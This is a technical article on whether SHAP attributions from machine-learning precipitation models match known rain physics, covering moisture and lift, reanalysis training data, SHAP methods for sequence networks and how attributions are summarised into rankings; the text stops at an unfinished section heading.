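# Do SHAP attributions from data-driven precipitation models agree with known physical mechanisms, and how far can that agreement be trusted?

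## How rain forms, and what a data-driven rain model is given

Data-driven precipitation models predict rain from patterns in past weather records instead of solving the equations of atmospheric motion. Some are neural networks, and others are large collections of decision trees. Each takes in a set of predictors, such as humidity, temperature and wind, and returns an amount of rain for a place or a map. *A Review of End-to-End Precipitation Prediction Using Remote Sensing Data* (Zeng and Wu, 2025) traces the statistical side of the subject back to 1972, when Harry Glahn and Dale Lowry estimated the probability of rain as a weighted sum of quantities from a numerical forecast. Anyone could read the weights in that sum, but a modern network has far too many weights, and they interact, so researchers compute attributions instead. An attribution is a number for how much one predictor contributed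 to one prediction, measured from a reference input called the baseline. SHAP, a popular tool for computing attributions, uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among the predictors.

Such analyses often end by comparing the result with textbook meteorology. *Physics-Guided Dual Decoding and Spectral Supervision for Global 3D Hydrometeor Prediction* (2026) describes a network that forecasts hydrometeors, the droplets and ice particles that make up cloud, rain and snow. Relative humidity at 700 and 500 hPa (roughly 3 and 5.5 km up), wind at 700 hPa and humidity near the ground ranked highly among its 93 input channels. The paper calls the top-ranked features broadly consistent with classical theory. *DPSformer* (2025), a study of heavy-rain prediction, applied a different attribution method to 27 predictors and reached a similar conclusion.

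Such a match may mean that the network has learned how rain forms, but it may also come from the way the network was designed. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) compared trained and untrained copies of a flood model with physics built into its architecture, and found that the untrained copies already gave storm surge attributions of the same order as the trained ones. The physical expectation may also be so loose that almost any ranking would satisfy it. Whether it is that loose depends on what the physics of rain predicts.

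### Moisture, lift and instability

Rain forms when moist air rises, expands, cools and can no longer keep all its water as vapour. Doswell, Brooks and Maddox, in *Flash Flood Forecasting* (1996), wrote the rate as a product:

*R = E · w · q*

Here *w* is the speed of ascent, *q* is the mixing ratio (the mass of vapour per mass of dry air), and *E* is the precipitation efficiency, the share of the incoming vapour that reaches the ground as rain. If air with 15 grams of vapour per kilogram and a density of about 1 kg per cubic metre rises at 1 metre per second, it carries 15 grams of water upward through each square metre every second, equivalent to 54 mm of rain an hour. At an efficiency of one half, about 27 mm an hour falls as rain. Doswell and colleagues call rates "moderately high" from about 25 mm an hour. In the broad, slow ascent of an ordinary low-pressure system, at perhaps 5 cm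 per second, the same air could give at most 2.7 mm an hour.

Because the ingredients multiply, the effect of humidity on rainfall depends on the other ingredients and changes from day to day. Very moist air that does not rise gives no rain, and doubling its moisture would not change that. Humidity also affects rainfall through *E*. Doswell and colleagues estimate that about 99% of the vapour in a deep storm condenses. The condensed water that does not fall as rain evaporates again, and dry surroundings speed up that evaporation, which lowers *E*. So a network could reasonably use specific humidity (the mass of vapour per mass of air) as a measure of moisture supply and relative humidity (the vapour present as a share of the amount that would saturate the air) as a measure of loss to evaporation.

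Thunderstorms and showers need instability as well. Temperature must fall with height fast enough that a rising, saturated parcel of air becomes warmer than its surroundings and keeps rising on its own. The parcel needs enough moisture to reach that point, and something has to lift it there. Large-scale weather systems usually lift air too slowly to do this in time, so the lift comes from smaller features such as fronts, sea breezes and the outflow of earlier storms. If a network's input maps have grid cells 30 or 100 km wide, they will often not show these features at all.

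### Converging moisture, and mountains

Air that flows together near the ground has to go up. Forecasters therefore use moisture flux convergence, the rate at which horizontal winds pile up vapour over a place. Banacos and Schultz, in *The Use of Moisture Flux Convergence in Forecasting Convective Initiation*, split it into two terms:

*MFC = −**V** · ∇q − q ∇ · **V***

The first term is moister air blowing in (**V** is the horizontal wind and *q* here is specific humidity), and the second is air of a given humidity converging. If evaporation is small and the first term alone accounts for the local change in vapour, the rain rate is roughly the second term summed over the depth of the atmosphere. This works quite well for large weather systems. In a 1965 study of one squall line, cited by Banacos and Schultz, vertically summed convergence accounted for 80% of the observed rain, and for 95%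 with the change in stored vapour included.

It works less well as a predictor of where storms start, because a capping inversion, a warm layer that stops rising air, can prevent storms even under strong convergence. The balance of the two terms also shifts with scale. Banacos and Schultz estimate that inflow of moist air is ten times larger than convergence at a scale of 1,000 km, that the two are comparable at fronts, and that convergence dominates along sea breezes and storm outflows. A model that takes its wind from a single station cannot compute convergence, which requires differences between neighbouring points. If wind ranks highly in such a model's attributions, it does so for some other reason, perhaps because wind direction identifies the type of weather.

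Mountains lift air more predictably. A wind of 10 metres per second blowing straight up a slope of 1 in 20 rises at half a metre per second. The air then sinks, warms and dries past the crest. A westerly wind should therefore raise the predicted rain on a west-facing slope and lower it in the valley behind. This makes the expected effect of a wind component clear at a single site, but almost meaningless for an average over a whole mountain range.

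### Why temperature has no fixed sign

The Clausius-Clapeyron relation links temperature to the vapour pressure at which air is saturated, *e*ₛ:

*(1/e*ₛ*) · de*ₛ*/dT = L / (R*ᵥ*T²)*

*L* is the latent heat of vaporisation, *R*ᵥ the gas constant of water vapour and *T* the temperature in kelvin. The expression gives a little over 7% more vapour per degree near freezing and a little over 6% between 20 and 25°C, usually shortened to "about 7%".

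Air with a vapour pressure of 18.7 hPa has a relative humidity of 80% at 20°C, where the saturation vapour pressure is 23.4 hPa. If the same air warms to 25°C, the saturation vapour pressure rises to 31.7 hPa and the relative humidity falls to 59%, although the air has lost no water. By the usual rule of thumb, the air must then rise about 1,070 metres before cloud forms, instead of 450, so on this account warmth works against rain.

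If relative humidity is held at 80% instead, a higher temperature has the opposite effect. At 25°C the air then has a vapour pressure of 25.4 hPa, so 36% more water is available to fall. The expected sign of the temperature effect therefore depends on which humidity variable the model is also given. A higher temperature should lower the prediction if that variable is specific humidity, because the relative humidity is then lower, and raise it if that variable is relative humidity, because the air then contains more water. Few expectations in the field make this distinction.

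Rain also affects temperature, because clouds block the sun and wet ground cools by evaporation. Trenberth and Shea, in *Relationships between precipitation and surface temperature* (2005), mapped the correlation between monthly mean precipitation and surface temperature for 1979–2002. Over land it was mostly negative, because wet summers are cool. At high latitudes in winter it was mostly positive, because storms bring mild, moist air and cold air cannot hold much water. Over the oceans they found both positive and negative correlations. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate panel, places the winter change of sign at about 40° latitude and adds local cases such as coastal Chile, where the correlation is positive all year.

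The cause of the negative summer correlation between temperature and rainfall is not fully settled. Berg and colleagues, in *Interannual coupling between summertime surface temperature and precipitation*, ran five climate models with and without interaction between soil moisture and the air. The results mostly supported the view that soil moisture causes the correlation, but in at least two of the models it remained widespread without that interaction. These results concern months and seasons. In an hourly forecast, the relationship may change within a day, because a hot early afternoon favours thunderstorms and the air at the station cools as soon as one arrives. Temperature six hours before the rain and temperature one hour before it could therefore correctly have opposite signs.

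### Expected signs

The table lists common predictors. A plus means higher values should raise the predicted rain. The last column matters most for judging a published claim of agreement.

| Predictor | Expected sign | When it holds | Could either sign pass as physical afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific humidity at 850 hPa; total vapour in the column | + | The air is rising | Hardly |
| Relative humidity, low and middle levels | + | The air is rising | Hardly |
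| Vertical motion | + for upward speed; − for ω, the rate of pressure change, which is negative in rising air | Moisture is present | No |
| Moisture flux convergence | + | No capping layer | Hardly: a cap explains a zero but not a minus |
| Wind component up a slope or onto a coast | + | One site, on the windward side | No for one site; yes for many pooled |
| Sea-level pressure | − | Rain from passing lows and fronts | Sometimes: a nearby high can steer moist wind onshore |
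| Convective available potential energy (CAPE) | + | Showery rain, with a trigger | Yes |
| Wind speed | none | Strong wind brings vapour; weak wind keeps a storm in place | Yes |
| Air temperature | none | Depends on season, surface, lead time and the humidity variable used | Yes |
| Rain in the preceding hours | + | Short lead times | No, but the sign reflects only that rain tends to continue |

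CAPE, the energy a buoyant parcel gains as it rises, is among the doubtful cases because even a modest value can favour flash floods. The National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning Operations Methodology* (2019) lists a CAPE below 1,000 joules per kilogram among the favourable conditions, together with relative humidity above 70% and winds in the cloud layer below 10 knots. Slow winds matter because they keep rain over one place for longer. A rain area 30 km long passes over a point in 50 minutes at 10 metres per second, but takes three hours and twenty minutes at 2.5 metres per second.

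For the predictors marked "yes", a researcher who looks at the attributions first will always find a mechanism that fits. An example from outside rainfall modelling shows how easily this happens. *A Feed-Forward Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Sustainable Desalination under Climate Uncertainties* (2025) used SHAP on a model of aerosol optical depth, a measure of haze, and explained the role of humidity by two opposing mechanisms. Both may well be real, but together they fit a positive attribution, a negative one or anything between, so no attribution could have contradicted the explanation.

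Rankings have the same weakness, and the input lists make it worse. *Skillful High-Resolution Ensemble Precipitation Forecasting with an Integrated Deep Learning Framework* (2025) uses a fairly typical set of 70 input fields: geopotential (in effect the height of a pressure surface), temperature, two wind components and specific humidity on 13 pressure levels, plus five surface variables. Every one of them has some textbook connection to rain, so almost any ranking, including one with humidity and wind at the top, would sound physical.

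The remedy is to write down the expectation before computing anything, specifying the predictor, its level, the sign of its effect, the kind of weather in which it should hold, and the result that would count as a failure. For example, "At this west-facing station in winter, westerly wind at 850 hPa raises the forecast and easterly wind lowers it" is a usable expectation, while "wind matters" is too vague to test.

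### What the networks read

Some rain models are sequence models, which read a series of past time steps, such as hourly values of eight predictors at a station over the last 24 hours, and predict rain for the next hour or day. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the steps in order and keeps a memory, with learned gates that control how much of it to keep, add to and pass on. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) does the same with fewer gates and no separate memory cell. Transformers process all the steps together and compute how much weight each step should give to each of the others. The input in this example has 24 × 8 = 192 numbers, and each can receive its own attribution. Researchers already use SHAP to explain such models elsewhere in Earth science. For example, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes its use on an LSTM for soil water.

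Convolutional networks slide small windows of weights across a map or along a time series to detect patterns such as a front or a sharp moisture gradient. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part II* (Chase, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) explains these networks to forecasters, along with the U-Net, a variant that returns a map about the size of the one it received. It also warns of an image-recognition network that learned to identify horses largely by a copyright mark on the photographs. A rain network could similarly rely on the season, or on rain that has already begun, and still score well.

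Yang, Hu and colleagues divide the data into observations and numerical model data in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* (2024). Forecasts for the next two hours or so rely mainly on radar, satellite and station measurements. For longer ranges, most networks train on a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical forecast model. ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is the usual choice and will remain so for a while, because ECMWF expects the first data from its successor, ERA6, towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

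### Where the rain in a reanalysis comes from

Observations closely constrain ERA5's temperature, wind and humidity in many places, but ERA5 uses almost no rain measurements apart from some radar data over the United States. ECMWF supplies total precipitation only from forecasts, which start twice a day from the ERA5 analyses. In these forecasts, a convection scheme and a cloud scheme compute the rain from the model's own temperature, moisture and motion. ECMWF's *Convective Cloud Processes and Precipitation* explains that the convection scheme predicts only the effect of clouds on the air around them, including rain, rather than individual clouds.

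A network trained on ERA5 rain therefore learns to imitate those schemes. Moreno and Durran's *Do Climate Models Need Microphysical and Convective Parameterizations to Generate Accurate Precipitation Fields?* (2026) shows how closely it can do so. They gave a U-Net 13 ERA5 fields, only three of them directly affected by moisture or cloud, and trained it to reproduce ERA5's three-hourly rain on a one-degree grid. Its correlation with ERA5 exceeded 0.9 over most of the globe. They then trained a similar network to predict satellite estimates of rain (NASA's IMERG product) from the same 13 fields. Compared with the satellite data, ERA5's daily peak of rain over land is too high and comes one to two hours too early. The second network followed the satellite data's daily cycle instead.

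The two networks take identical inputs but have learned different relations between variables such as afternoon warmth and rain. SHAP could describe each network correctly. Attributions from the first would also look physically sound, because the ECMWF schemes are based on textbook physics, but they would reflect the early peak too. Their agreement with theory would then partly be agreement with the theory used to produce the training data.

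Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues, in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model trained on satellite observations* (2026), cite findings that ERA5 produces rain about twice as often in the tropics as several satellite products. They also show that its heaviest 1% of rainfall is less than half of IMERG's across the islands of Southeast Asia. They retrained ECMWF's operational AI forecast model on IMERG rain. Compared with the version trained on ERA5, the new version overpredicted drizzle by a third less and produced 68% of the observed number of events above 50 mm a day, up from about 30%. However, Schmitt and colleagues point out that satellite rain is inconsistent in places with the ERA5 humidity and vertical motion used as inputs. A network trained on both therefore also has to learn to correct the mismatch, and some of the importance that SHAP assigns to humidity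 may come from that correction.

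## Computing SHAP values for a sequence model

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In a rain model, the players are the inputs, and the proceeds are the difference between the forecast and the model's baseline output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and showed that several older attribution methods also explain a prediction as a baseline value plus one number per input.

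### The Shapley formula

The SHAP value of input *i* is

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

The sum runs over every subset *S* of the *n* inputs that does not contain *i*. |*S*| is the number of inputs in the subset, and *v(S)* is the model's prediction given only those inputs. The right-hand bracket is the change in the prediction when input *i* is added to *S*. The left-hand bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* when the inputs are added one at a time in random order. An input's SHAP value is therefore the average change in the prediction when that input is added, over all possible orders.

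A toy rain model with two inputs is small enough to work by hand:

*rain = 2 + 4h + 3w + 5hw* (in mm)

Suppose a model forecasts precipitation from two binary inputs, humidity (moist or dry air) and ascent (present or absent). The baseline, dry air without ascent, gives 2 mm. Moist air alone gives 6 mm, ascent alone gives 5 mm, and the two together give 14 mm. If humidity is added first, it adds 4 mm and ascent then adds 8 mm. If ascent is added first, it adds 3 mm and humidity then adds 9 mm. Humidity's SHAP value is the average of 4 and 9, or 6.5 mm, and ascent's is the average of 8 and 3, or 5.5 mm. The two values sum to the 12 mm difference between the baseline and the forecast. Each value equals what the input adds alone plus half of the 5 mm that appears only when both are present.

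The same equal split applies to the rain rate *R = E · w · q*, because it is a product. With a baseline of zero for all three factors, SHAP attributes exactly one third of the rain to each factor every day, however moist the air or strong the ascent, so it cannot rank them. The attributions differ only when the baseline has ordinary, non-zero values.

### What the three properties guarantee

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by three properties. *Local accuracy* means the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. *Missingness* means an input marked as absent gets an attribution of zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every subset of the other inputs, its attribution does not fall. For example, if the 5 in the toy model becomes 7, humidity adds 11 mm instead of 9 mm when it is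 added second, and its SHAP value rises from 6.5 to 7.5 mm.

Only the Shapley formula satisfies all three properties within this family of methods. Lundberg and Lee take this from earlier game theory, chiefly a 1985 result by Young. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) points out that Lundberg and Lee did not prove their own version, and restates the properties formally.

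Consistency is the least obvious of the three, and tree models show why it matters. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) compares SHAP with the older Saabas method, which follows a sample down the tree and credits the input used at each split with the change in the average prediction. Suppose all four weather states in the toy model are equally common, so that the average rain is 6.75 mm. In a tree that splits on humidity first, the average goes from 6.75 to 10 and then to 14, which gives humidity 3.25 mm and ascent 4 mm. In a tree that splits on ascent first, it goes from 6.75 to 9.5 and then to 14, which gives ascent 2.75 mm and humidity 4.5 mm. The two trees make identical predictions, but ascent gets more credit in the first and humidity gets more in the second. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) explains that the Saabas method fails because it does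 not average over all orders of the inputs. SHAP does, and gives humidity 3.875 mm and ascent 3.375 mm in both trees.

The solution is guaranteed to be unique only once the researcher has chosen how to calculate *v(S)*. The choice is needed because most trained models cannot run with some inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee define *v(S)* as the average prediction given the known inputs. Conditional SHAP follows this definition and replaces the missing inputs with values that are likely given the known ones. Marginal SHAP takes the replacements from the baseline without regard to the known inputs, which is much easier but amounts to assuming that the inputs are independent. Two studies can therefore report different SHAP values for the same model.

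### Choosing the output, the layout and the players

SHAP explains a single number. A rain network may return a map or several lead times, so the researcher must choose one value to explain, such as the rain in one grid cell or the average over a region. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that combining outputs before computing the attributions is fast but can hide finer structure. If a westerly wind adds 3 mm to the predicted rain on one side of a mountain and subtracts 3 mm on the other, its attribution for the average of the two places is zero.

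Many rain networks predict the natural logarithm of 1 plus the rainfall, because a few very wet days would otherwise dominate training. SHAP values for these networks add up in logarithms, so a given value doesn't correspond to a fixed number of millimetres. A value of +0.7 roughly doubles "1 plus the rainfall", which takes a forecast from 1 mm to 3 mm, or from 20 mm to 41 mm.

For a network that predicts the probability of rain, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) supports explaining the score just before it is converted to a probability. In the paper's example, one strong input raises the probability by 0.5. Adding a second, equally strong input can't raise it further because it is already at its ceiling, so each input's attribution falls to 0.25. When the score is explained instead, each input keeps its full contribution.

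SHAP can also explain a forecast's error instead of the forecast itself. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, tested this on a mortality model by switching body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data. The attributions for the prediction barely showed the mistake, while those for the error revealed it among people who had died, though not clearly among the others. The same check could help detect pressure data in the wrong units in a rain model.

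The number of subsets to evaluate depends on how the inputs are grouped into players. A sequence model that reads 30 days of seven variables has 210 input numbers. If each number is a player, the formula requires predictions for 2²¹⁰ subsets, about 1.6 × 10⁶³, which no computer could evaluate. If each variable is one player, with all 30 days included or left out together, there are only 128 subsets. A compromise is to split each variable into three periods, such as the last two days, the eight before and the rest, which gives 21 players and about 2.1 million subsets.

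Published tools reflect similar choices. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) mentions two: TimeSHAP, which gives values for variables and for time steps, and WindowSHAP, which gives values for windows of time. The same question arises for height in atmospheric models. In *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes*, Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026) trained a network to predict 88 outputs from 244 inputs (11 variables at 22 levels, plus two single values). A full set of attributions for one column of air at one moment therefore has 21,472 numbers.

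Grouping inputs also changes their SHAP values. Take a model in which rain is 12 mm if yesterday's humidity, today's humidity and today's ascent are all high, and zero otherwise. If the three inputs are separate players, each gets 4 mm, so humidity gets 8 mm in total and ascent 4 mm. If the two humidity inputs are grouped as one player, humidity and ascent get 6 mm each. The model and the forecast are the same in both cases, but humidity gets more credit in the first because it enters as two players. A predictor supplied for 30 days or on 13 pressure levels can have the same advantage over one supplied once, wherever the network multiplies them.

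Owen values avoid this by sharing the difference among the groups first and then dividing each group's share among its members. In the example, each day's humidity gets 3 mm and ascent still gets 6 mm. Hertel and colleagues use them to treat past electricity demand as one group before splitting its share by day. Humidity rankings from two studies are comparable only if both studies grouped humidity in the same way.

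### Methods for any model

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, runs the model on a selection of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, with one coefficient per player. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make these coefficients equal the SHAP values when the regression covers all subsets. The weights for the empty and full sets are infinite, which forces the coefficients to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for those two sets.

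In the toy model, humidity alone adds 4 mm and ascent alone adds 3 mm, but the coefficients must sum to 12 mm. The best fit splits the remaining 5 mm equally, which again gives 6.5 mm for humidity and 5.5 mm for ascent.

KernelSHAP only requires the ability to run the model. It usually computes marginal SHAP values, so it runs the model on unrealistic input combinations. It is also slow, because each subset of players requires one model run per background sample. Seven grouped players have 128 subsets, so with 100 background samples each forecast takes 12,800 runs. With 210 players, KernelSHAP can sample only a tiny fraction of the subsets, and the values will vary each time the calculation is repeated.

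The Permutation Explainer in the SHAP software treats the Shapley value as an average over the orders in which inputs can be added. It draws a few random orders, adds the inputs one by one in each, then goes through the order in reverse. Hertel and colleagues report the computation needed for a network that forecast electricity demand a week ahead from 2,184 inputs. With ten orders, both directions and 100 background samples, one explanation took 4,368,000 model calls and about 484 seconds. Grouping the inputs into 13 players cut this to 26,000 calls and 3.5 seconds. For the rain example, the same settings need 420,000 calls with 210 players and 14,000 with seven. The exact calculation for seven players needs 12,800 calls, fewer than the approximation.

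### Methods for particular models

TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values for decision trees by using the tree's structure, without sampling subsets. It can handle a 30-day history only if each day of each variable is a separate column, and the trees do not represent the order of the columns. In the default mode, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes, the baseline comes from the training data recorded in the trees, so the user may never have chosen one. TreeSHAP cannot explain an LSTM, a GRU or a transformer.

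DeepSHAP is the usual choice for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method that runs the network on the real input and on a reference input, records how much each internal unit differs between the two, and passes these differences back from the output to the inputs, layer by layer. Chen and colleagues show that the right way to approximate SHAP values is to do this separately for many background samples and average the results:

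*φ(x) = (1/|D|) Σ φ(x, b)*, summed over the background samples *b* in the set *D*

The SHAP project's own LSTM example uses 100 background samples and two runs per sample, so each prediction takes 200 runs for all 210 inputs, compared with 420,000 for the Permutation Explainer. The method needs fewer runs because it replaces each non-linear part of the network with a straight line between its two states. This approximation is good when the inputs' effects mostly add, and poorer when they interact over several layers.

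GradientSHAP picks a random background sample and a random point on the straight line between it and the real input. It computes the gradient at that point, multiplies it by the difference between the real input and the background sample, and averages the results over many draws. The SHAP documentation calls these averages expected gradients. The method needs a model with gradients, so it does not work on tree models. The user chooses the number of draws, which affects how noisy the estimates are.

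Even with unlimited draws, the gradient method's values can differ from SHAP values. The two agree for the toy model with a single baseline, where the gradient for humidity rises from 4 to 9 along the line and averages 6.5. But if rain were *h²w*, the gradient method would attribute two thirds of the forecast at *h = w = 1* to humidity and one third to ascent, while SHAP would attribute half to each.

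The most recent of these approaches, SHAPformer (Hertel and colleagues, December 2025), is a transformer designed for computing SHAP values. It can leave out an input by setting its attention score to minus infinity, which gives the input zero weight. During training, each group of inputs has a 50% chance of being hidden, so the network learns to forecast from partial information. Computing SHAP values then takes one run for each subset of groups, or 128 runs for seven groups, and no background samples.

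On the electricity data, SHAPformer produced exact SHAP values for 13 groups in 0.6 seconds. Its forecast error was about 1% higher than that of an ordinary transformer, and training took more than ten times as long. The number of runs doubles with every added group. "Exact" refers to the sum over subsets, but the network's predictions from partial inputs are learned and have errors. On artificial data with a known answer, SHAPformer came close for most inputs but gave the month too little importance.

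Researchers cannot apply SHAPformer to an existing precipitation network and must train a new one. On the real data, SHAPformer ranked past demand first, while the Permutation Explainer, applied to an ordinary transformer, ranked the hour and the weekday above past demand. Because the two networks were almost equally accurate, the comparison cannot show whether the rankings differ because of the methods or because the networks learned different things.

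| Method | Works on | Cost of one forecast from 30 days of 7 variables | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Any model | 12,800 runs for 7 groups | Noisy with many players |
| Permutation Explainer | Any model | 420,000 runs for 210 players; 14,000 for 7 groups | Slow; noisy with few orders |
| DeepSHAP | Neural networks | 200 runs for 210 players | Depends on how it treats gates |
| GradientSHAP | Models with gradients | One gradient per draw | Can split interactions differently from SHAP |
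| TreeSHAP | Decision trees | No sampling of subsets | Not for sequence models |
| SHAPformer | Its own transformer | 128 runs for 7 groups | Needs a specially trained network |

The run counts assume 100 background samples, except for SHAPformer, which uses none.

### Gates in LSTMs and GRUs

LSTMs and GRUs pose a problem for DeepSHAP because they multiply signals by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and DeepSHAP needs a rule for attributing each product to the gate and the signal. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the paper on the later version of DeepLIFT, lists recurrent networks among its open questions. In *WIP*, a proposed change to the SHAP software on GitHub, a contributor calls the handling of LSTM and GRU layers in TensorFlow "a pretty longstanding issue".

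In the toy model, the term *5hw* can stand for a gated product, with humidity as the signal and ascent as the gate. Three rules are in use:

| Rule for the product | Humidity | Ascent | Sum (should be 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the joint effect equally | 6.5 | 5.5 | 12 |
| Treat the gate as a fixed weight | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Use the ordinary gradient | 9 | 8 | 17 |

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the effect of a product be split equally between its factors, which agrees with SHAP here. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) instead treats gates as weights, so the signal receives all the attribution. The ordinary gradient counts the joint effect twice.

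Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, argue for giving the signal all the attribution, because a gate's purpose is to control the flow of information, not to carry it. They tested several rules with layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method, on an LSTM that classified the sentiment of film reviews. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences, in order of attribution, and measured the change in accuracy. Giving everything to the signal identified influential words about as well as the best other methods, while an equal split did little better than choosing at random. That equal split is cruder than the one by Shrikumar and colleagues, because it gives half to the gate even when the gate equals its reference value.

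The argument about gates is harder to make for rain, because ascent determines how much the available moisture matters, and a network might learn to put that kind of control in a gate. An LSTM feeds every input to both gates and signals, so we cannot tell in advance where ascent will act. If it acts mainly through gates, an attribution rule that ignores them will rank ascent too low, and a reader may conclude that the network relies on moisture alone.

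An LSTM's forget gate, which controls how much of its memory the model keeps at each step, affects how attributions are distributed over time. Arras and colleagues show that, in a simplified LSTM, the relevance of an input *T* steps back is multiplied by all *T* forget-gate values since then. With a forget gate of 0.9, an input from ten days ago keeps 35% of its weight, and one from 29 days ago keeps 5%. Attributions that fade smoothly with lag could reflect how quickly the effects of past weather on soil and air fade, but the architecture could produce the same pattern.

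### Checking the sum

The last step is to check that the SHAP values sum to the forecast minus the average output over the background samples, the total given for DeepSHAP in the SHAP documentation. In the toy model, using the ordinary gradient at the gate fails this check because the sum is 17 mm instead of 12 mm. The check also fails if the SHAP values are in logarithms and the forecast is in millimetres.

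Checking the sum is a weak test, however. Treating the gate as a fixed weight gives the right sum but a ranking far from SHAP's. KernelSHAP and the Permutation Explainer pass by construction, because KernelSHAP's regression forces the sum to match and each random order in the Permutation Explainer runs all the way from the baseline to the forecast. For those two methods, a correct sum doesn't show how noisy the attributions are. For an LSTM, a more useful check is to run the Permutation Explainer on a few forecasts, with the same 210 players and the same background samples, and see whether DeepSHAP ranks the inputs the same way.

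### Other attribution methods in rain studies

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a single baseline to the real inputs. It averages each input's gradient along this line and multiplies the average by that input's total change. As with SHAP, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the baseline and at the real inputs. GradientSHAP is the same calculation averaged over many baselines. For the toy model, integrated gradients gives 6.5 and 5.5. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* cites earlier work in which integrated gradients and SHAP gave almost identical results for the same baseline, and adds that they can differ where inputs interact strongly. Points along the line may also represent weather that never occurs.

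Input-times-gradient, which is simpler still, multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. In the toy model at *h = w = 1*, humidity gets 1 × (4 + 5) = 9 and ascent gets 1 × (3 + 5) = 8. These sum to 17 mm, more than the 12 mm they are supposed to explain. The method implicitly uses a baseline of zero. If the inputs are standardised, zero is each variable's average, so humidity gets no credit on a day when it is average. The gradient alone is the local rate of change, so it measures sensitivity rather than attribution.

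Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to how much it contributed. The user has to choose a rule for every layer. One common rule adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero, and in ReLU networks it comes close to input-times-gradient. Another rule distributes only positive contributions. It can work for finding what produced a downpour, but it can never show dry air as a reason for a low forecast.

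### From thousands of values to one ranking

Published rankings usually summarize multiple SHAP values, and the order of the summary steps can determine which predictor ranks first. The table gives invented SHAP values in mm for two forecasts, with each predictor measured six hours and one hour before the rain.

| Predictor | Forecast A (6 h, 1 h) | Forecast B (6 h, 1 h) | Absolute values, then sum over lags | Sum over lags, then absolute value | Signed mean |
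|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific humidity | +1.0, +1.5 | +0.5, +1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| Temperature | +3.0, −2.5 | +2.0, −2.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Westerly wind | +1.5, +1.5 | −1.5, −1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The last three columns are averages over the two forecasts, and each ranks a different predictor first. Temperature ranks first when absolute values are taken before summing over the lags, because a warm afternoon raises the forecast, a warm last hour lowers it, and both effects add to the total. When the lags are summed first, these effects cancel and temperature ranks last. Wind then ranks first because its effect is strong in both forecasts, though in opposite directions. In the signed mean, the effects of every predictor except humidity cancel.

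All of these summaries are valid, but they measure different things. Taking absolute values first measures how strongly the network responds to individual input values, while summing the lags first measures a variable's net effect on each forecast. But taking absolute values first adds up noise. Thirty daily SHAP values of 0.1 mm with random signs come to 3 mm, more than a real effect of 2 mm from a variable that has only one input value. Hertel and colleagues work with groups, so effects within a group cancel before they take the absolute value.

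Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-TransUNet Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Source Precipitation Merging*, describe averaging SHAP values over samples and grid cells to get one number per predictor. Their description of this step does not mention absolute values. If the average is signed, a predictor that raises predicted rainfall in one region and lowers it in another could average out to nearly zero.

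The signed mean can also be zero for an important predictor. For a linear model, an input's marginal SHAP value is its weight times its deviation from the background average. If the explained forecasts are also the background set, these deviations average to zero, and so does every predictor's signed mean. The signed mean is informative only for a selected group of forecasts, such as the wettest days, compared with a broader background.

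The signed mean also cannot be used to test the expected signs, which describe whether a higher value of an input raises the forecast. A positive SHAP value means only that the input raised this forecast relative to the baseline. On a dry day, a network that uses humidity correctly should give humidity a negative SHAP value. The test therefore has to examine how the SHAP value changes with the input. In the table, westerly wind has a signed mean of zero, but if forecast A had a westerly and forecast B an easterly at a west-facing station, the network behaved as the physics of slopes requires.

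Two common plots keep this information. A SHAP summary plot has a row for each predictor, with a dot for each forecast. The dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the predictor's value. If the moist days lie on the right and the dry days on the left, higher humidity raises the forecast. A dependence plot shows a predictor's value against its SHAP value, so it also shows thresholds and changes of slope.

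For a sequence model, a grouped SHAP value covers 30 daily inputs, so the analyst must choose which day's value to plot it against. Hertel and colleagues, who had 168 past values of electricity demand and 168 forecast hours, plotted only the demand exactly one week before the predicted hour, and only for the forecast 24 hours ahead. For rain, plots against yesterday's humidity and last week's humidity may have opposite slopes, so if a study shows only one of them, the sign the reader sees may depend on which day it plots.

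## Choosing the baseline

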